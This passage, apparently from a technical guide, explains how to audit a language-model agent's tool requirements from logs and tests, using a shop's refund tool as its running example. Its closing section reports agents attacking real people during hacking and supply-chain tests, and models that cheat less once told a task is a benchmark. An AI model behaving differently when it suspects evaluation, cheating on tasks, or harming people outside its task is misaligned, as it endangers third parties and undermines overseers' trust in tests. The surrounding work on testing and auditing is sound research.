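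Gaps can also hide the reason for a failure. In call 4 of the original log, the agent asked for a refund without loading the order, and the tool refused. The table lists the order as within the refund window, but the agent couldn't have known this because it hadn't seen the purchase date. Without that value, a closed window could explain the refusal in call 4, as it does in call 3, and the auditor can no longer conclude that the tool requires F (the order is loaded). If the agent then loads the order and tries again, the purchase date appears in the log, and the auditor can use it to fill in the missing value for call 4.

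Gaps that follow a known rule are less harmful. Bolander and colleagues give the example of an agent that can see whether a light is on only from the same room. Their learners work out what the actions do and what the agent can observe in each state. One version of the algorithm in Gösgens and colleagues' 2026 paper keeps its guarantee when the learner can see some facts only if they concern objects the agent could act on at that moment. In both cases the state determines what is visible, whereas in the refund log visibility also depends on whether the agent chose to check.

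### What to log instead

The remedy is to record the relevant facts whether or not the agent asks for them. The harness could read V, W and M from the shop's database just before and after every call to issue_refund, much like the read-only probes that Fu and colleagues use. The harness can work out F from its own record of the conversation. With all four fluents recorded, η is 1. The agent shouldn't see these readings, since they could change what it does next.

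If reading everything is impractical, the harness can choose calls at random, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the agent or the customer. It should make one choice per call and, if the call is chosen, record the values both before and after it. If it does this for 10% of refunds, η is 0.1 and about 2,400 conversations are enough. If it chooses the "before" and "after" readings separately, each with a 10% chance, η is only 0.01 and the bound rises to about 24,000. The harness could instead record one of the four fluents, chosen at random, at every refund. Because the theorem never uses two fluents at once, η is then 0.25 and the bound is about 940.

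Random readings also let the auditor check for harmful gaps. The auditor can't estimate η from the ordinary log, because η depends on calls whose values are missing. But if the readings show unverified customers receiving refunds while the ordinary log shows none, the gaps are not random.

For existing logs, the auditor may be able to recover some values from other systems. An identity service may keep the time of each check, and the shop's database may keep a history of approvals. Permissions inside the payment system are harder to recover, since the shop may have no way to read them. Changes by other people remain a problem even with new logging, because a manager could approve a refund between the first reading and the call. Taking the readings as close to the call as possible makes this less likely, and a database that can lock the order until the second reading can prevent it.

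## Wrong records, random failures and changing tools

Suppose the refund agent's log contains 100 calls to issue_refund that all started from the same state, with the order loaded and within the refund window and the customer verified. The tool accepted 90 and refused ten. A tool with fixed preconditions can't do this if the log is correct. Unless the log omits a relevant fact, there are three likely explanations.

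The records may be wrong. Perhaps the tool accepted all 100 refunds and the harness logged ten slow replies as errors. The failures may also be random, for example if an overloaded payment service drops one request in ten. Or the tool may have changed, which is the obvious suspicion if it accepted the first 90 calls and refused the last ten.

Each explanation needs a different remedy. An auditor can correct wrong records by comparing them with another source, such as the bank's records. If the outcome depends on chance, the auditor has to estimate success rates. If the tool has changed, some of the old records describe a version that no longer exists.

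### How a false success removes a real precondition

Stern and Juba's elimination rule removes a literal from the preconditions after one success in which the literal does not hold. If the harness wrongly records one refusal of a late order as a success, the rule drops W (the order is within the window), and no number of correct records will restore it.

If 0.5% of the recorded successes are really refusals of late orders, the chance that W survives n records is 0.995ⁿ, which is 0.37 after 200 records and 0.007 after 1,000. More successes from a correct log make the model less strict but never unsound, whereas more data from this log makes it worse. After 1,000 records, the model almost certainly allows late refunds that the tool would refuse.

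An error in the recorded state does the same damage as an error in the recorded outcome. If 1% of the records of successful refunds wrongly list the order as late, W has a 13% chance of remaining a candidate after 200 records.

False failures distort the most permissive hypotheses instead. Suppose the agent finally asks for a refund for an unverified customer, with everything else in order, and the server happens to be down. The learner will conclude that the tool requires V (the customer is verified). An auditor would then believe the tool checks identity, when it would have sent the money if the server had been up.

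### When no hypothesis is left

A wrong record can also contradict the rest of the log. After the original four refund calls, the possible preconditions were {F, W} and {F, V, W}, where F means that the order is loaded. Suppose the log lists a fifth call as a success. The order was loaded, the customer was verified and a manager had approved the refund, but the window had closed. Both remaining lists include W, so the call should have failed under either one, and no list of preconditions fits all five records.

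Aineto and Scala call this a *collapse* of the version space. It is a useful alarm, because it shows that the examples are noisy or that the true model isn't among the hypotheses. However, it doesn't show which. For the refund log there are at least four explanations:

- The fifth call really failed.
- Call 3, the earlier late refund, failed because of a server outage and not because of the window.
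- The tool accepts late refunds that a manager has approved, which a plain list of conditions can't express.
- The shop extended the refund window between the two calls.

Removing either call 3 or call 5 makes the log consistent again, so the auditor can start with those two calls. The bank's records would show whether the fifth refund went through, and the error text from call 3 might mention the window. If neither explains the inconsistency, the auditor can repeat both calls on a copy of the system.

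A false success doesn't always contradict the rest of the log. If the log contains only successes, an empty list of preconditions fits them all, however many of them are false. The effects can still expose the error if the log also records R, "the order has been refunded". A real refund changes R from false to true, but a false success leaves R false, so no list of effects fits both records.

A long log with even a small error rate will almost inevitably contain a contradiction. Detecting one is therefore not much help, and the learner needs a way to tolerate a few exceptions.

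### Thresholds and probabilities

The simplest repair is a threshold. For example, the learner could drop a literal only if it was false in more than 2% of the recorded successes. With the same 0.5% rate of false successes as before, and assuming that the errors are independent, the two rules compare as follows:

| Recorded successes | Chance that W survives elimination | Chance that W survives with the 2% threshold |
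|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 98.6% |
| 200 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 400 | 13% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | over 99.99% |

With 400 records, the threshold wrongly drops W only about 0.02% of the time, and more data helps again.

The drawback is that the learner keeps conditions that are almost always true, even if they are irrelevant. Suppose a manager approves 1% of refunds, and approval has no effect on whether the tool succeeds. "No manager has approved the refund" is still true in 99% of successes. After 400 records, this false precondition has a 98% chance of still being on the list, and the chance rises with more records. The model would then rule out refunds that a manager has approved.

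To choose a threshold, the auditor also needs to know roughly how common false successes are. They can estimate this by checking a random sample of recorded successes against the bank's records. If all of about 600 sampled successes are real, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%.

*Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces* (Lamanna and Serafini, 2024) replaces the cutoff with the probability that each fact is a precondition or effect, given the whole log. The resulting models were more accurate than those of earlier systems and much better for solving new planning problems.

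A probability can also show when the log provides little evidence. Suppose three of 400 recorded successes involved late orders, and false successes would produce about two such records. If the tool didn't enforce the window and 10% of refunds were for late orders, the log should contain about 40. Three is far fewer, so the tool almost certainly requires W. But if only 1% of refunds would be for late orders, the log should contain about four, and three is plausible whether or not the tool requires W. An auditor who started out 50% confident that it does would end up 48% confident.

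### Weighted constraints and classifiers

Another approach is *weighted MAX-SAT*, which turns each piece of evidence into a logical constraint with a weight. A solver then looks for the model that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight, so the other constraints can outweigh those from a few wrong records. Yang and colleagues' ARMS uses this method but assumes that the records are correct.

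*Learning Action Models from Plan Traces with Disordered Actions* (Zhuo, Peng and Kambhampati, 2019) adapts it to logs with wrong facts and actions in the wrong order. If a fact appears before an action more often than a set threshold, the paper's system, AMDN, adds a constraint that the fact is a precondition. For two neighbouring actions, it adds constraints for both orders and weights each by how likely that order is. This could be useful for agents that make several calls at once, since the harness may log the results in the order they arrive.

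Zhuo and colleagues tested AMDN on three planning domains, with 120 traces each, and on cooking instructions from the web. On the cooking data, they compared the learned models with ones they had written by hand:

| Action sequences | AMDN | ARMS | AMAN, an earlier system for noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 65.1% | 68.2% |
| 400 | 88.2% | 73.2% | 75.6% |

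In the planning domains, AMDN's accuracy also fell more slowly than that of the other two as noise increased, but AMDN did worse than both when the log recorded few of the facts. Its rule for preconditions has another weakness for an auditor: it counts how often a fact is present, not how often the action succeeds without it. If managers approved half of all refunds and the other half succeeded without approval, approval could still pass the threshold for a precondition.

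*Learning STRIPS Operators from Noisy and Incomplete Observations* (Mourão, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2012) trains a noise-tolerant classifier for each action and each fact to predict, from the state before the action, whether the action will change the fact. Each classifier is a *voted perceptron*, which combines the predictions of many simple classifiers and gives more weight to those that made correct predictions for longer. To turn a classifier into a readable rule, the system takes a state for which it predicts a change and removes facts one at a time, starting with the least important, until removing another would make the rule cover a case in which no change happened. It then merges the rules for each action into one list of preconditions and effects.

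In each of five planning domains, Mourão and colleagues generated up to 20,000 random actions, half of which failed. They flipped 1% or 5% of the facts in the recorded states and, in some tests, hid up to 90% of them. After about 5,000 examples, the error rate was below 10% in all cases. However, the rate counts errors as a share of all the facts that could appear in the model, so a poor model can still have a low error rate. For example, if a tool has two real preconditions out of 50 possible ones, a model that lists none has an error rate of only 4% for its preconditions.

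The method also relies on a lack of change to detect failures. `issue_refund` changes none of the original four fluents, so its successes and failures would look the same unless the log included R.

OHCAM, the system in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, scores each hypothesis, subtracting one fixed penalty for each wrong prediction and another for each extra condition. A wrong prediction doesn't eliminate a hypothesis. OHCAM therefore keeps a precondition only if the failures it explains outnumber the successes that contradict it by a margin that depends on the two penalties.

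The researchers gave OHCAM 250 actions per domain and corrupted between 0% and 40% of the facts. Its planning success declined gradually, while the other systems' fell sharply. They also tried it on a robot arm with about 5% noise from its camera and movements, and OHCAM's models solved all 15 test tasks. In one of the two robot domains, an elimination-based algorithm by Mordoch and colleagues learned a model that couldn't produce a plan for any task.

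Favoring simple explanations makes OHCAM less cautious. {F, W} and {F, V, W} predict all four outcomes in the original refund log equally well, so OHCAM would choose the shorter list. That list happens to be correct, but OHCAM would also choose it for a tool that did check identity, because the log would be identical.

These experiments used random errors, but software often makes the same error every time. Suppose issue_refund immediately replies "accepted" and a nightly check then rejects every late order. If 10% of requests are late, 10% of the recorded successes will contradict W. The 2% threshold will drop W, and the other methods will also count these records as good evidence. The auditor can find such errors only by checking the outcome independently.

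### Tools that succeed only sometimes

A correct log can still contain different outcomes for the same call in the same state. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) extends elimination to actions whose effects depend on chance. Its algorithm, SAM+, still assumes fixed preconditions and finds them by intersecting the states before all accepted calls. The rule that a literal can't be an effect if it was false after a successful call no longer works, because the effect may not have happened that time.

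SAM+ instead estimates a range for each effect's probability. If a literal was false before n calls and became true in k of them, the range is

k/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the chance that the true probability lies outside the range. For example, if 188 of 200 accepted calls led to a refund, the estimate is 94%, and with δ = 0.05 the range is 84% to 100%. With 2,000 calls and the same success rate, it narrows to 91% to 97%. SAM+ uses a tighter formula for effects that have always happened, so 200 refunds out of 200 would give a range of 98.5% to 100%.

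With a smaller δ for each range, all of them are correct at once with high probability. A planning program can then choose the plan with the best guaranteed chance of success, using the lower end of each range. Juba and Stern prove that if the policies in the log reach their goals with probability p, this planner will succeed with probability at least p − ε. The number of trajectories that is enough is

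m ≥ 4096|A|²|F|³L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ε⁴) × ln(4|F||A|/δ),

where |A| and |F| are the numbers of tools and fluents, and L is the average number of steps in a trajectory. For 20 tools, 50 fluents, ten steps and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ trajectories, compared with 44,000 for tools that always behave the same way. The formula does show that the requirement grows polynomially, but no shop will ever have that many customers. The ranges are more useful in practice, since an auditor can calculate them from whatever log is available.

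To use SAM+, an auditor must separate refusals from chance failures. If the payment service drops a valid request, the auditor should count the record as an accepted call without the usual effect. But if the auditor counts a refused late order as an accepted call, the intersection will no longer include W. The error flag may be the same in both cases, so the auditor has to use the error text to tell them apart.

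SAM+ also assumes that a call's effects are independent. Suppose issue_refund sends the money and emails the customer 90% of the time, and otherwise does neither. A model with independent effects would predict that 9% of calls send the money without an email, which never happens. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) allows effects to be linked in this way. Its algorithm assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes, each of which can change any number of facts. The learned model permits an action only in states where its predictions are accurate. Given enough trajectories that reach goals of a certain kind, the model will very probably contain plans for such goals too. The number of trajectories needed grows polynomially if the number of outcomes per action is bounded.

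### Repeated attempts from similar states

Inferring an effective precondition requires more than one attempt per state. Suppose the agent uses a tool once in each of 100 different states and succeeds in 90. It may have a 90% chance of success in every state, or it may always succeed in 90 states and always fail in the other ten. A second attempt in each state would distinguish these possibilities, because about 18 states would have one success and one failure in the first situation and none would in the second.

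Ordinary logs contain few exact repeats, so the auditor has to pool attempts from similar states, such as those with the same values for the fluents that seem to matter. The auditor should choose these groups before looking at the outcomes, or at least test them on new data. Otherwise, some groups will look reliable only because the agent was lucky.

To be 95% confident that the success rate in a group is at least 90%, the auditor needs 29 successes in a row. For a rate of at least 95%, the auditor needs 59 in a row, or 92 successes and one failure. These attempts must be independent. Three tries in the same conversation don't count as three attempts from the same state, because the agent can see its earlier errors.

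### How to tell that a model has expired

A correct model can become outdated when someone updates the tools or the agent. If a tool becomes less strict, a sound model stays sound but rejects some calls that now work. If the tool becomes stricter, the model may allow calls that the tool now rejects.

*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) shows that successful runs reveal only some of these changes. If the shop drops its refund window, the first successful late refund contradicts the old model. But if the tool starts to require verification, the log of an agent that always verifies customers will not change.

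Nayyar and colleagues' system, DAAISy, looks for lost abilities by comparing plans. If the agent always follows the shortest plan to its goal, and its plan is now longer than the shortest one under the old model, some action must have become less useful. For example, a rover that once needed a half-full battery to collect a rock may now need a full one and have to recharge first. Language-model agents often take unnecessary steps, so a longer plan is weaker evidence of a lost ability in their case. But their logs include failed calls, and if a call is refused when the old model predicted success, that is a direct sign of a change.

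DAAISy then tests the suspicious parts of the model by asking what the agent can do in a simulator. It might take a state in which an action worked, remove one fact and try the action again. In six planning domains, Nayyar and colleagues changed half of the model's entries and gave DAAISy one record of ten actions. An earlier algorithm that learned the model from scratch needed many more queries to reach the same accuracy:

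| Domain (entries in the model) | Queries with DAAISy | Queries from scratch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers (402) | 61 | 316 | 5.2 |
| Termes (134) | 27 | 115 | 4.3 |
| Blocksworld (52) | 11.4 | 40 | 3.5 |
| Satellite (50) | 9 | 34 | 3.8 |
| Miconic (36) | 7.7 | 32 | 4.2 |
| Gripper (20) | 6.5 | 15 | 2.3 |

DAAISy uses fewer queries because it skips parts of the model that look unchanged, so it can miss changes. When more than half of the model's entries had changed, its accuracy was at least 70% in five of the six domains. The earlier algorithm always finds the correct model if it can run all its queries. Both need a simulator, and DAAISy assumes deterministic actions and fully visible states.

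An auditor can run similar tests for issue_refund on a copy of the shop's system. The auditor finds a state in which a refund works, then makes the call once in that state and once with each of the four fluents reversed. If the preconditions are a plain list, these five calls identify all of them. They would reveal a new identity check even if the agent never triggers it. Testing 20 tools with 50 fluents this way takes 1,020 calls, which is practical to repeat after every update if the copy is easy to reset.

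Without a test copy, the auditor can watch for unexpected refusals. Suppose that, normally, 1% of the calls the model allows fail because of outages. An alarm that goes off when five or more of 100 such calls fail will be false about 0.3% of the time. If an update raises the failure rate to 10%, the alarm will catch it 98% of the time. But for a rarely used tool, collecting 100 calls can take a long time. The harness should also log the versions of the agent's model, prompt and tools, so that the auditor doesn't have to infer an update from its consequences.

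### Recent data or plentiful data

Discarding the whole log after every update would be wasteful. If only the language model changes, the old calls are still good evidence of what the tools require, but the old success rates were measured on a different agent. If the tool changes, both the calls and the success rates may be out of date.

For success rates, the choice depends on the size of the change. Suppose the log contains 900 runs from before an update, 94% of them successful, and 100 from after it. If the new agent's true success rate is 80%, combining all the runs gives an estimate of about 92.6%, which is precise but 12.6 points too high. The 100 new runs alone would give an estimate within about eight points of the truth 95% of the time. If the true rate had dropped only to 93%, the combined estimate would be off by about one point, while an estimate from the new runs alone could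 be off by five. The old data therefore helps only if the change is small compared with the uncertainty in the new data, and the auditor usually doesn't know in advance whether it is.

A common compromise is to give older runs less weight. If each run counts 1% less than the one after it, the estimate is about as precise as one from 200 equally weighted runs, no matter how long the log is. Even if all 200 runs succeeded, the auditor could be 95% confident only that the success rate is above about 98.5%. To show a higher rate, the auditor would need a longer period without changes or many more test runs of the current version.

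## Telling a tool's requirements from the agent's habits

Suppose the refund agent's log records every fluent at every step, contains no errors, covers a period without updates and is as long as the auditor likes. The auditor still can't tell whether issue_refund requires V (the customer is verified), because the agent never requests a refund without verifying the customer first.

### Why a longer log doesn't help

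The argument has three premises:

1. The agent decides when to call issue_refund, and it does so only when V is true.
2. When V is true, a tool that requires V and a tool that ignores V respond in the same way.
3. The agent would verify customers first with either tool.

If all three hold, both tools would produce the same log with the same probability, so the log is not evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

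In a hypothetical log, all 10,000 refund requests are made with the order loaded (F), the order within the refund window (W) and identity verified (V). The tool accepts 9,900 of them, and random outages, which affect 1% of calls, stop the other 100. The probability of that sequence of results is 0.99⁹⁹⁰⁰ × 0.01¹⁰⁰ whether or not the tool checks identity. The ratio of the two probabilities is exactly 1, so an auditor who was 50% confident that the tool checks identity remains 50% confident after seeing the log.

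If the agent always verifies customers before requesting refunds, a larger log won't show whether the tool requires verification. A larger log would help if the agent occasionally forgot. If it forgot to verify one customer in 1,000, a log of 100 refunds would probably contain no such case, but a log of 10,000 would contain about ten, and the tool's response to them would show whether it requires verification. Correcting wrong entries wouldn't solve the problem either. Those entries might make it look as if a few unverified customers had received refunds, but the corrected log would still be equally consistent with a tool that requires verification and one that doesn't.

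Each additional habit doubles the number of precondition lists that fit the log. If the agent always does five things before a refund, and the tool may or may not require each of them, 32 lists fit equally well.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. The agent may verify customers because the tool once refused an unverified one and the agent saved a note about it, or because its developer trained it with a tool that checks identity. The habit would then be weak evidence that the tool checks identity, because the company's policy explains it just as well. If every agent trained with a checking tool verifies customers, and so do 95% of those trained with a tool that doesn't check, observing the habit raises the auditor's confidence that the tool checks from 50% to 51%. Seeing the same habit in more refunds doesn't raise it further.

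### How learning programs break the tie

A program that has to output a single model must still give an answer about V, and that answer comes from the program's design, not from the log. SYNTH, the algorithm in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, puts every fact that was true whenever the agent used an action into that action's precondition, so a constant habit always ends up there. Kikaj and colleagues suggest the opposite default for their system, which would prefer to treat a fact as uninvolved unless the evidence shows otherwise.

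*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a robot that drives a truck between locations that all happen to be blue. A program that only observes the robot may infer that the truck can leave a location only if it is blue. To prevent this error, some programs delete from the preconditions any fact that no action can change, such as the color. This rule fails if the robot can also paint locations, because the color can then change and the false precondition stays.

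This rule would get both doubtful facts wrong for the refund agent. No call opens or closes the refund window, so the rule would delete W even though the tool requires it. The agent's identity check changes V, so the rule would keep V, which the tool ignores.

### Fixed sequences and easy cases

Suppose the agent also checks the shipping status before every refund. If the order of the two calls were random, the chance of seeing the same order 10,000 times would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A statistical test would therefore report an overwhelming association, and it would be right that the order isn't a coincidence. But the cause may be a line in the agent's prompt. A better clue is whether the later call uses something that the earlier one returned. If issue_refund needs a payment reference that only the order lookup provides, the agent can't skip the lookup. (Even then, the customer might have the reference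 in a confirmation email.)

An agent's choices can also distort success rates. Suppose that a manager's approval (M) has no effect on whether a refund succeeds, but the agent is much more likely to ask for it when an order is complicated, and it also gets complicated orders wrong more often:

| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple orders | 98 of 100 (98%) | 784 of 800 (98%) |
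| Complicated orders | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All orders | 152 of 190 (80%) | 790 of 810 (97.5%) |

If the log doesn't show which orders were complicated, the auditor sees only the bottom row. With a threshold of θ = 0.90, "no manager has approved the refund" then looks like an effective precondition. This is *confounding*, because the order's complexity affects both the approval and the outcome.

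The overall success rate has the same weakness. The agent succeeded in 942 of these 1,000 cases, or 94%. If it started passing complicated orders to a human colleague, its rate would rise to 98% without any improvement in the agent. An operator who then gave it every order, expecting 98%, would see a lower rate.

According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), such comparisons of logged data give the same answer as an experiment if the log records the full state, no unrecorded factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions and states. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, proves a related result that doesn't need the full state. It requires only that the robot's choice depend on nothing but the recorded history, along with coverage and some technical assumptions.

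A language model's choice depends only on the text it receives and on chance, so a harness that saves the full text seems to meet this condition. But the auditor must then compare runs with the same text, and hardly any two conversations are identical. If the auditor replaces the text with a few fluents, the agent may have received quite different text for two orders with the same fluents, and confounding can return.

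The refund agent's logs lack coverage because the agent always makes the same choice. *WhatIf* points out that such a policy provides no evidence about the alternatives, even when there is no confounding.

The agent's habits distort effective preconditions less when the run begins with the customer's first message. The customer's situation determines that starting state, and unverified customers write to the shop every day. But if the sub-goal begins halfway through a conversation, the agent's earlier calls have shaped the state it starts from.

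### Mistakes, other agents and source code

The auditor may be able to break the tie without running any tests.

The agent's two mistakes worked like small experiments. Without them, the original log would not have shown that the tool requires F and W. A refund request for an unverified customer would be just as useful, whether the tool accepted or refused it. To learn from a refusal, the auditor has to assume that the state caused it rather than an outage, and that any reason in the error text is accurate. A more careful agent makes fewer such mistakes, so its log reveals less about its tools.

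The operator can also create some variety on purpose by having the harness occasionally skip a harmless habit, though it should never skip an identity check. If the harness blocked the shipping check in 1% of conversations, 10,000 refunds would include about 100 without the check. For comparison, *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* made a fifth of the actions random in the expert demonstrations given to rival programs.

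Logs from other agents or the shop's human staff can help separate the tool's requirements from the agent's habits, because these users may have different habits. If one successful refund in the pooled log went to an unverified customer, the tool doesn't require the customer to be verified. This assumes that everyone used the same version of the tool and that it treats all users alike, which may be false if staff accounts have extra permissions. Pooling logs also helps only if the users' habits differ, and ten agents with the same model and prompt will probably all verify the customer first.

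Pooling logs from different agents doesn't work for effective preconditions, because these are specific to each agent. If one agent handles 95% of gift-card orders correctly and another handles 5%, a pooled rate of 50% describes neither agent. Another agent's log can show that the tool would accept a call, but not that the refund agent would make that call or fill in the right amount.

Documentation gives only the declared precondition, which may not match what the tool does. Source code is much better evidence, and a few lines might be enough to show what issue_refund requires. But the auditor has to assume that the shop is running the version they read and that no other system adds a check. For example, issue_refund may contain no identity check because the payment provider performs one.

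### Interrogating an agent

The auditor can deliberately make the calls that the agent avoids. In the simplest test, the auditor starts from a state in which a refund works, makes V false and tries the refund again. This is easy if the auditor can set each fluent directly and already knows a state in which the call succeeds. Often neither is true, and the auditor needs a method for choosing tests.

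*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) presents a program that does this, called agent interrogation. The program needs a list of the agent's actions, a simulator where the agent can carry them out, and a vocabulary of facts that the program can check in any simulated state. The agent doesn't have to know the vocabulary.

Each question consists of a starting state and a plan. For instance, a truck and a package are both at location 1, and the plan is to load the package, drive to location 2 and unload it. The agent runs the plan in the simulator and answers with the number of steps that worked and the final state.

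There are too many candidate models to check one by one. An action may require a proposition to be true, require it to be false, or work either way, and it may make the proposition true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Verma and colleagues exclude two of these nine combinations as redundant: requiring a proposition to be true and then making it true, and requiring it to be false and then making it false. That leaves seven combinations for each pair of an action and a proposition. Two actions and five propositions make ten pairs, so there are 7¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10⁸, possible models.

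The program therefore builds the model one slot at a time, where a slot is the role of one fact in one action's preconditions or effects:

1. It takes the partial model so far and writes three versions of it, in which the new slot is positive, negative or empty.
2. For two of these versions, it looks for a question on which they disagree. It gives a planning program a problem that contains two copies of the world, one for each version. The goal is to make the copies differ or to reach a step that only one version allows. The plan that solves this problem becomes the question.
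3. It asks the agent and discards any version that predicted a different answer.
4. It repeats this with the other pairs of versions, then moves on to the next slot.

Rejecting a partial model also rejects every way of completing it. In the example with 2.8 × 10⁸ models, if one answer shows that the first action doesn't require the first proposition to be true, it rules out two of the seven combinations for that action and proposition, which eliminates about 81 million models.

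Sometimes a plan fails because an action has a precondition the program hasn't considered yet. The program then looks for a similar state in which the failed action works, and tests one at a time the facts that differ between the two states.

Verma and colleagues tested the method on ten domains from the International Planning Competition, with up to 60 random starting states for each, and on two games whose simulators returned only images. For the games, they wrote classifiers to recognise the facts in each image. The program found the correct model in both games, and they report correct models for the competition domains too. These are some of the results:

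| Domain | Slots | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 30 | 17 |
| Miconic | 80 | 39 |
| Termes | 308 | 134 |
| Rovers | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban (images) | 210 | 201 |
| Doors (images) | 40 | 252 |

In the competition domains, the program always needed fewer questions than there were slots, but in Doors it needed about six questions per slot.

For comparison, Verma and colleagues gave random three-step traces to FAMA, the system that finds a model consistent with whatever records it receives. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner. But its accuracy fluctuated as it received more traces, so a user without the correct model wouldn't have known when to stop.

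For the refund tool, the decisive question starts with F and W true and V false, and its plan is a single call to issue_refund, without the verification the agent habitually does first. A language-model agent might refuse to follow this plan or add an identity check, so an auditor who wants the tool precondition should have the harness send the call directly. For an effective precondition, the auditor should instead set up the starting state, give the agent the sub-goal and let it choose its own calls.

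### Why tests reveal causes

Verma and Srivastava explain the advantage of interrogation in terms of interventions, meaning changes that an outsider makes to a system to see what follows. An auditor can intervene by choosing the starting state, which reveals preconditions, or by choosing the action, which reveals effects. In the refund log, V is always true because the agent makes it true. In a test, the auditor sets V, so a difference in the outcome can't come from the agent's habits.

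Some facts are hard to change on their own. For example, making a customer unverified might also log them out. If the refund then failed, the auditor wouldn't know which change caused the failure.

Verma and Srivastava prove that a model learned by interrogation contains all the true causal relationships and no false ones. The proof assumes that actions are deterministic, the full state is visible and the system doesn't change during questioning. They contrast this with learning from observation, which can add false preconditions, such as the blue paint, and miss real ones. If every trip in the data stays within one city, the data can't show whether the truck can leave it.

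They also cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the broader claim that observation alone can't produce a causal model. That claim is too strong for tool logs. Under the conditions in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, logged data do give the right answer, and two mistakes were enough to show that issue_refund requires F and W. But an auditor who only observes has to wait for an informative call, which may never come.

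Interrogation takes far fewer questions when the agent can report the preconditions of an action that fails, a case Verma and Srivastava consider. Two questions per action are then enough, one in a state where the action is sure to fail and one in a state where it works. A tool whose error messages listed all its requirements would be equally easy to learn. Learning 20 such tools would take 40 calls, compared with 1,020 for changing 50 fluents one at a time. But the agent may have to try an action in every possible state to work out its preconditions.

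### Exploring conditional effects

Interrogation as described assumes that an action always has the same effects. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* presents OHCAM, a system that drops this assumption and learns by acting in the environment. One of its test cases is a robot that wipes plates. Wiping with a clean sponge cleans the plate, wiping with a dirty one makes it dirtier, and wiping also knocks off any soda can on the plate. A demonstrator who always uses a clean sponge and an empty plate would never reveal the last two effects.

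OHCAM keeps a set of competing hypotheses, each with a probability. Before it acts, it computes what each hypothesis predicts for each candidate action, and it favors actions on which the predictions disagree most, as measured by entropy. Suppose it assigns equal probability to {F, W} and {F, V, W} for the refund tool. Both predict success for a verified customer, so that call has an entropy of zero. For an unverified customer, one predicts success and the other failure, so the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two outcomes. OHCAM would therefore try the refund for the unverified customer. Because it may take several steps to reach an informative state, OHCAM also simulates short sequences of actions and takes the first step of the most promising one.

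After 100 actions in each of six planning domains, OHCAM's models solved at least 96% of the test problems in five domains and 70% in the sixth. No other system exceeded 95% in more than two domains, although most learned from expert demonstrations. Part of OHCAM's advantage comes from its choice of actions, since the other systems did better with data OHCAM collected than with random data.

This approach has two limits for agent tools. OHCAM requires a fully observable state, and partial observability was left to future work. It also scores an action only by the information it would provide, so it could send real money to an unverified stranger.

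### Objections to testing

**A test can do real harm.** Refunds are fairly easy to reverse, but a deleted account or a published message may not be. The harm can also extend beyond the organisation running the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of hacking ability in which AI agents had internet access, to match the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people outside the task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests.

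Auditors usually test risky calls on an isolated copy. They can also make fewer of these calls by testing only cases where the remaining hypotheses predict different results. For issue_refund, that takes a single call, which can use a dummy customer account owned by the shop.

**The copy may behave differently from the real system.** Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits any errors in the simulator, and they propose formally verifying simulators as a remedy. For a shop, the most likely problem is a simulated payment provider that accepts every refund. If the real provider checks identity, the test will wrongly suggest that there is no identity check.

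Replaying the log on the copy and comparing the results can't show whether the copy is right about the identity check. The log contains only verified customers, so a copy with the check and a copy without it would both reproduce the logged results perfectly. The auditor needs to make at least one call for an unverified customer on the live system, and can use the dummy account for this too.

**The agent may suspect a test.** This doesn't matter for tool preconditions if the harness sends the calls, but an effective precondition depends on what the agent does when it believes the situation is real. Recent models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

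Suspicion might be harmless unless it changes behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a blogger called peralice gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence said the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them tentative.

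Anthropic's own figures also suggest that awareness of being tested affects behavior. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, on transcripts of automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, this awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much behavior changes, or whether the change is for the better.

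An agent can behave worse when it believes its situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an attempt by Claude Mythos 5 to attack real people through their software supply chain during an AISI test. When they recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent behaves at least as badly in deployment as in a test, or at least as well. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thought its targets were simulated.

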